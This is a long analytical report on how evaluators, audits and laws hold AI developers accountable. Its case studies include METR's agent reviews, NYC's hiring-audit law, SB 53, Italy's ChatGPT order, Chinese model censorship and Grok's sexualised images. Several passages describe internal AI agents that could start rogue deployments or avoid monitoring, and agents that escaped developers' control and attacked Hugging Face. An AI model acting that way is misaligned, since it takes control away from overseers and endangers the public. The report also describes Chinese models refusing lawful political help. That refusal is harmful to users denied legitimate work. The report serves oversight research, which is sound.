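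METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The report concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without METR telling anyone. If a company with bad results had left, the industry would have looked safer even though no company had changed anything.

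METR also says that it depends on good relations with developers, and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although such comparisons seemed to be what prompted the makers of facial-analysis software to act. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator that admits this is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Still, METR softened its reports even though it had no financial stake in the result.

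The same concern affected METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that the researchers edited their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They say that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

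Economists have measured how such dependence affects audits in another industry. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the factories used to choose and pay themselves. For two years from 2009, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 factories.

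The economists randomly divided the factories, leaving 240 under the old system and moving 233 to a new one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not from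 better auditors.

Emissions from factories under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most.

The regulator could close a factory in either group or cut off its water and electricity. The experiment shows that honest audits make an existing threat more effective, but it can't show whether they would have reduced pollution without one. It also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

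A second experiment by the same economists, run in Gujarat over the same period, suggests that more testing is not enough either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspections at some factories raised compliance only slightly. The regulator mostly saved its harsh penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra random inspections found few of those.

AI developers choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once chose their pollution auditors. METR is probably under less pressure to report favorably than those auditors were, because it takes no fee for its risk assessments, publishes under its own name and would lose its reputation if outsiders caught it misreporting. But outsiders would struggle to catch it. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's soot again, but a second team can repeat a test on an unreleased model only if the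 developer lets it.

Two parts of the Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire evaluators, and a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. Random assignment is harder to copy, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and a lottery might pick one without the right skills. The independent body could draw from a list of qualified evaluators instead.

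### The arrangements of 2026

Embedded evaluators should find the first steps of the chain easier, since they work inside the company. Anthropic announced the broadest arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

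METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly dispute the redactions. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and much wider access.

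SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic understandably wants to see how evaluators behave before trusting them with more, but this means new evaluators have to please the company before they can publish freely.

OpenAI's main experience of such arrangements before November was a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring temporarily.

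Reuters reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. That is the only step left, and it would take a short return visit.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different job. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits, and it can question saved copies of the model and read records of the model's behaviour in training. METR has also provisionally agreed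 to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

The third organisation, Transluce, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Goodfire may do useful work, but we would not choose it to warn the public if OpenAI's training were unsafe.

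| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Two |
| Period | Announced in October 2026 | Four months | Three weeks, July to August 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods | Internal code and documents |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | With staff OpenAI approves | With some technical staff |
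| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with independent conclusions | Broad summary |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI's right, and evaluators could not disclose them independently |

Payment is harder to compare. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but developers give it access to, and free use of, their models, which it also needs for its other research. Faculty, which Anthropic plans to use for testing, is part of the consultancy Accenture. Neither Reuters nor the magazine Mother Jones, which compared OpenAI's four agreements, reports what the other evaluators earn. The Gujarat results suggest that these figures matter.

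Even the best of these arrangements is small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its scheme to the permanent examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR and Redwood had so much material to read after the Hugging Face attack that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's.

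Small teams can still find problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A team of that size is good at showing that a problem exists, but when it reports nothing about some part of the company, we learn little about whether that part has problems.

### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

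Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The November terms are narrower, most obviously for conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

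Critics see a retreat. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it cites come from OpenAI and the assessors.)

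OpenAI replies that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the assessors will have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the pledge. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to discuss her work with a colleague in another team. OpenAI's argument that no standards exist yet is also weak, because a month earlier Anthropic had given METR wider access and METR had published a proposal for how such assessments should work. But Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise. Its terms are already better than the usual practice in one respect, because METR and Apollo will examine training itself, which evaluators who saw only a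 finished model could not do.

### What a legal duty would add

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Developers can voluntarily agree to all of this and later change their minds. A law could require three different things of them, and each would fix a different step between an evaluation and the developer's response.

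A duty to grant access would have its largest effect on the evaluator's independence. If a company couldn't end her access after a harsh report, she would have less reason to leave out an unflattering claim. The duty would also cover developers that haven't invited any evaluators. A duty to publish would stop companies from withdrawing from an assessment without disclosing it, though the law would need to allow redactions for real secrets. An official who can read the unredacted report could settle disputes about the redactions.

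A duty to act is harder to write, because evaluators sometimes make mistakes and a small nonprofit shouldn't be able to stop a product over one disputed test. The law could instead require a developer to answer each serious finding by a deadline, either with a fix that the evaluator can test or with published reasons for doing nothing. Under the EU AI Act, officials can go further by running their own evaluations and ordering corrections.

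With the invented numbers from earlier, guaranteeing either access or publication alone would raise the chance of a confirmed fix from 9% to 11%. A duty to respond that raised the developer's response rate from 50% to 90% would bring it to 16%, and a right to retest that raised confirmation from 40% to 90% would bring it to 20%. All four together would bring it to 57%. A legislature that required only publication would therefore gain little if developers could ignore what evaluators published.

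Evaluators could also lose something if the law compelled developers to respond. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as colleagues partly because nothing they say leads directly to a fine. If their answers could lead to one, lawyers might attend the interviews and engineers might write less down. Evaluators might also have to use tests that legislators or officials had fixed years earlier, while models got better at recognising them. METR can currently refuse an assignment whose terms would make its work misleading, but a licensed auditor with a legal deadline might have to sign a report anyway.

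These costs could be large without outweighing the gains. If fear of penalties halved the chance of a valid result, from 70% to 35%, the four duties together would still give a 28% chance of a confirmed fix, three times the original figure. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by penalising developers for obstructing an evaluator or ignoring her findings, not for problems they helped her find.

The choice of evaluator would matter even with all of these duties. When compulsory audits begin in Illinois in 2028, developers will hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The law bans financial ties, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Legislators could remove much of that incentive by having a public body choose the auditor and pay the fee from a charge on developers.

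## Does law change the systems or only the paperwork?

Illinois will require independent audits of AI, as New York City has since 2023 for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. New York City's law has so far produced little paperwork and no clear change in the software. Laws elsewhere have had more effect. Developers now write some of their safety documents to satisfy California and the European Union, an Italian order changed ChatGPT as a product, and Chinese rules have probably changed how models behave.

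### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, many of whom buy their hiring software from another company. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) explains that since 5 July 2023 an employer has needed an independent bias audit for any automated tool it uses in hiring. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

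The audit compares how often the tool recommends people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although someone could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

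For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study could not show that employers who posted no audit had broken the law. The rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8, either because the tools were fairly good or because employers with bad results did not post them.

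The New York State Comptroller later audited the city agency that enforces the law, and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The agency had found one possible breach among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those 17 are only suspected breaches, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

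Like the students, the agency struggled to spot breaches when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A law that relies on employers to identify themselves will mostly reach the honest ones. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it can improve the software only if employers start refusing to buy tools with bad audit results.

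### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice apply to developers directly, and their effect on documents is easier to trace. Twelve companies had already published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the law has probably affected what the frameworks contain more than whether they exist.

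Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own summary of each revision would have informed a reader of the changes. For 64% of changes, the summary did not clearly identify what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not mention even the general type of commitment.

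The summaries did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", relative to the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the acceleration with "historical rates" and gives no number, but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

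The table divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The last row is calculated from Zhu's counts.

| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the developer's summary did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |
| New commitments, as a share of all material changes | 26% | 43% |

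The first row shows no sign that legal duties made developers more open about their revisions. SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, so it is mildly reassuring that the share of changes that weakened commitments fell slightly, as the second row shows. The rise in new commitments could be an effect of the law, but Meta's rewrite accounts for 57 of the 121 added since January 2026. Without Meta, their share would be 32%.

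These differences are too small, and based on too few revisions, to attribute to the law. Models also became more capable over the same period, which gave developers other reasons to rewrite their policies. Claude models did much of the classification for the study, and no second person checked it independently. Zhu found that using a different model for the classification moved the percentages by a few points but did not reverse the main results.

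Part of the problem is that a developer can satisfy both sets of rules with a paragraph about its general reasoning. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and the EU code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment and the direction of each change, which would take little work because the developer already has the old and new texts.

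Even the existing duty may not affect every developer. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes by the study's definition. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a breach, and the statute does not define "material modification".

The law has also led developers to write extra documents. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework, which had gone through four versions by July 2026. Its changelog describes all four, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

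SB 53 should have a clearer effect on model reports, because it sets the deadline that was missing when Google reported late on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that a developer must now publish the report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can still dispute whether a new version is "substantially modified" enough to need a report, but it should no longer be able to put off a report by calling a public release experimental.

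### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model's hacking ability as "High". The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level to guard against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and said OpenAI appeared not to have them.

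OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

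The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because a company can avoid almost any duty if it may decide what its own rules mean on the day it releases a product. But a court might accept OpenAI's reading, particularly if the older text supports both readings. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. His office had announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It may therefore have lacked the staff to judge such a dispute in February.

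### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, has changed a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the Italian case to 30 March, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

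The Garante then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI brought ChatGPT back on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Garante's announcement that day described several changes:

- OpenAI explained what personal data it used to train its models, and gave people in Europe a form for objecting.
- People could ask the company to erase false information about them.
- Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.
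- New users had to give a date of birth, so that OpenAI could turn away children under 13.

The order most likely led to the Italian age check, since OpenAI introduced it for Italy on the Garante's terms. Another change is harder to attribute. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that this came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. The ban may have sped up its release, but only OpenAI's internal plans could show by how much.

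None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain its model. The company told the Garante that it could not yet correct a false statement the model made about someone, so it offered erasure instead. The order changed what users saw and could refuse, but had much less effect on what the model had already learned.

On 2 November 2024, 19 months after its first order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a public awareness campaign. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the grounds included training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and not telling people enough about it.

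A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the case began but had since set one up in Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe, so none remained in force after the annulment.

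The order probably worked better than the fine because OpenAI lost a national market at once and could get it back by meeting a published list of conditions. The €15 million fine was small for OpenAI by late 2024, and it came long after the company had made the changes. The annulment did not undo the changes. By then, a setting to keep conversations out of training had become an ordinary part of ChatGPT.

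### What Chinese models refuse

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They must also register a service before launching it. Companies had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

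A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. The developer writes one set of test questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Developers must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

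*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It takes requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changes only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerns China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the share of English-language requests that each group of four models refused.

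| Developers | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same help with Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to help mobilise people for pro-government causes, compared with 23.6% of requests only to express pro-government opinions. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Three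 of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so mistaking it for mobilisation does not explain the refusals.

Counting refusals can miss part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models avoided giving help without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting refusals can also overstate the effect, because, as *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes, a model may decline to discuss a politician because it doesn't know who the person is.

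### Separating the rules from the training data

Models built outside China also repeat some of the Chinese government's preferred views. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The likely reason is that state media supply much of the Chinese text that models learn from. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose American developers are not bound by Chinese content rules.

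The American models' refusals give a rough idea of how much other causes might explain. Moving a request from abroad to China raised refusals by 62.1 percentage points among Chinese models and 22.9 points among American ones. If the American figure reflects whatever makes any model cautious about Chinese politics, about 39 points remain for Chinese developers' own data, choices and legal duties. This remainder is large, but it is not an estimate of the law's effect, and Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot show that regulation caused the difference.

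Still, the rules are the most plausible explanation for a good part of this behavior. Training on state media could lead a model to praise the government, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would refuse to help with a pro-government rally. Developers usually add refusals deliberately, and Chinese developers have to test for them before launch. The law also partly determines the training data, because China controls its media by law and tells developers which sources to reject.

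Researchers could learn more by testing versions of one company's model from before and after August 2023. They could also compare its Chinese service with a copy of the weights running abroad, which would show which restrictions come from filters on the service and which come from changes inside the model. Any restrictions in the weights would also affect someone who downloads the model in another country, such as Brazil.

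If the law did cause much of this, the effect is among the deepest that any AI law has had, and it makes it harder for people to criticise their government or organise a lawful petition. A law's effectiveness therefore doesn't show whether it is worth having. These rules are effective because the government controls whether a service may launch, and Amodei wants to give American regulators that power too, for safety reasons. Whether that would be a good idea depends heavily on how narrowly the statute defined the grounds for refusal and whether developers could appeal to an independent court.

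### Is law too slow?

The EU AI Act is the usual example of law lagging behind technology. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later, on 2 August 2026.

| Date | Step in the EU AI Act | What OpenAI had reached |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, released in 2020 |
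| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | ChatGPT, a week old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | GPT-4, nine months old |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o, released in May |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, released the same month |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | GPT-6 Astra, in testing and a month from release |

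The original proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, much of the time after ChatGPT appeared, so it is fairer to count from ChatGPT's launch. From then, the duties took 32 months to take effect and the powers to enforce them took 44. Even so, OpenAI went from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, almost to GPT-6 in the meantime.

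Companies prepare for laws in advance, so the law had effects before its enforcement date. The code of practice was available a year before regulators could fine anyone, and Anthropic published its first compliance framework in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. These early effects were mostly on documents, which companies can prepare easily. We have much less evidence that developers changed how they trained a model because a regulator would gain powers a year later.

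Legislators can also write rules that stay useful as the technology changes. The AI Office can exempt a model above the Act's computing threshold or include one below it, as METR (2026) notes. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, according to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A law can require developers to assess and control serious risks, which can cover models nobody had imagined when it passed, instead of requiring them to pass a named test that may be useless by the time the requirement takes effect.

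Other governments have moved much faster than the EU. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect about a year after it was introduced. But Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, and SB 53 required less. China published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023 and applied the final version four months later. China's speed suggests that much of Europe's delay came from negotiations among 27 governments and an elected parliament, which give the people affected by a law more chance to object to it.

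### Postponed in Europe, contested in Washington

A law can also be delayed after it passes. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring software, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably comply while the technical standards were unfinished.

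That reason has some merit, since Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires audits but leaves most of the method unspecified. But the delay also favors companies that waited over those that prepared on time. European job applicants may not get the law's protections against biased hiring software until more than six and a half years after the original proposal. The amendment did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI-generated intimate images.

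In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the administration told agencies to limit some funding to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, according to Mondaq. After California passed SB 53, Senator Ted Cruz promised to try again and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*).

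President Trump's executive order of December 2025 went further and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois later completed laws of their own.

The attempts to override state law have therefore not stopped the main frontier laws so far. They may still have weakened those laws, for example by making legislators more cautious or companies less willing to spend money complying with rules that Congress might remove. Evidence of either is hard to find, because legislators rarely announce which clauses they left out of a bill and why.

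### Laws that already exist

Officials can use general laws sooner than new AI laws because the general laws are already in force and officials know how to apply them. The Garante acted ten days after ChatGPT's data breach, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to a whole community. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

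OpenAI says that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint is reasonable, because a lawsuit binds only the companies in it, while a statute such as SB 53 applies to all large developers. General laws may also fit AI badly. A court has to decide whether a flawed testing environment is a public nuisance, and in the Italian case the regulator acted quickly but lost on jurisdiction three years later.

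The suit's potential penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted a violation for every user OpenAI allegedly misled, the total could be far larger.

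California also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, which could affect its systems more than the money would. The judge would then have to decide what safe testing requires, and SB 53 offers little guidance because it lets each developer write its own framework.

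## Which pressures changed image generators and companion chatbots

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. By then, several American families had sued chatbot companies after the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots. In both cases, researchers, campaigners, courts, regulators and legislators pressured the companies, and they changed their products. The order of events rules out some explanations for those changes but can't prove any.

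### Counting Grok's images

Anyone could ask Grok's account on X to alter a stranger's photo, and it would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in about nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

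Because the images were public, outsiders could start counting them almost immediately. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found that 53% of a sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day.

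Two larger estimates followed. The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at about 3 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, or 65%, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children and covered a longer period, 11 days.

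CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and software can also misjudge a person's age. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes pictures of people who don't exist. Even if most of the images were of invented people, the number of real victims would be very large. For comparison, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

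### What xAI changed, and when

X first responded by blaming its users. It warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal images could lose their accounts or face legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The table lists the company's later changes alongside what governments were doing.

| January 2026 | Government action | Change to Grok |
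|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | India and Britain demand answers from X | None announced |
| 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | Only paying users can make images on X |
| 10–12 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | None announced |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing |
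| 16 | California's attorney general orders xAI to stop producing illegal images | None announced |
| 26 | The Commission opens a formal investigation | None announced |

Both changes left gaps. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the paywall applied only on X, while the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. The second restriction covered all X users, including subscribers. PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reports that X also promised geo-blocking to stop Grok from making such images where they are illegal. But the standalone image tool, Grok Imagine, could still produce explicit pictures.

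### Did the limits work?

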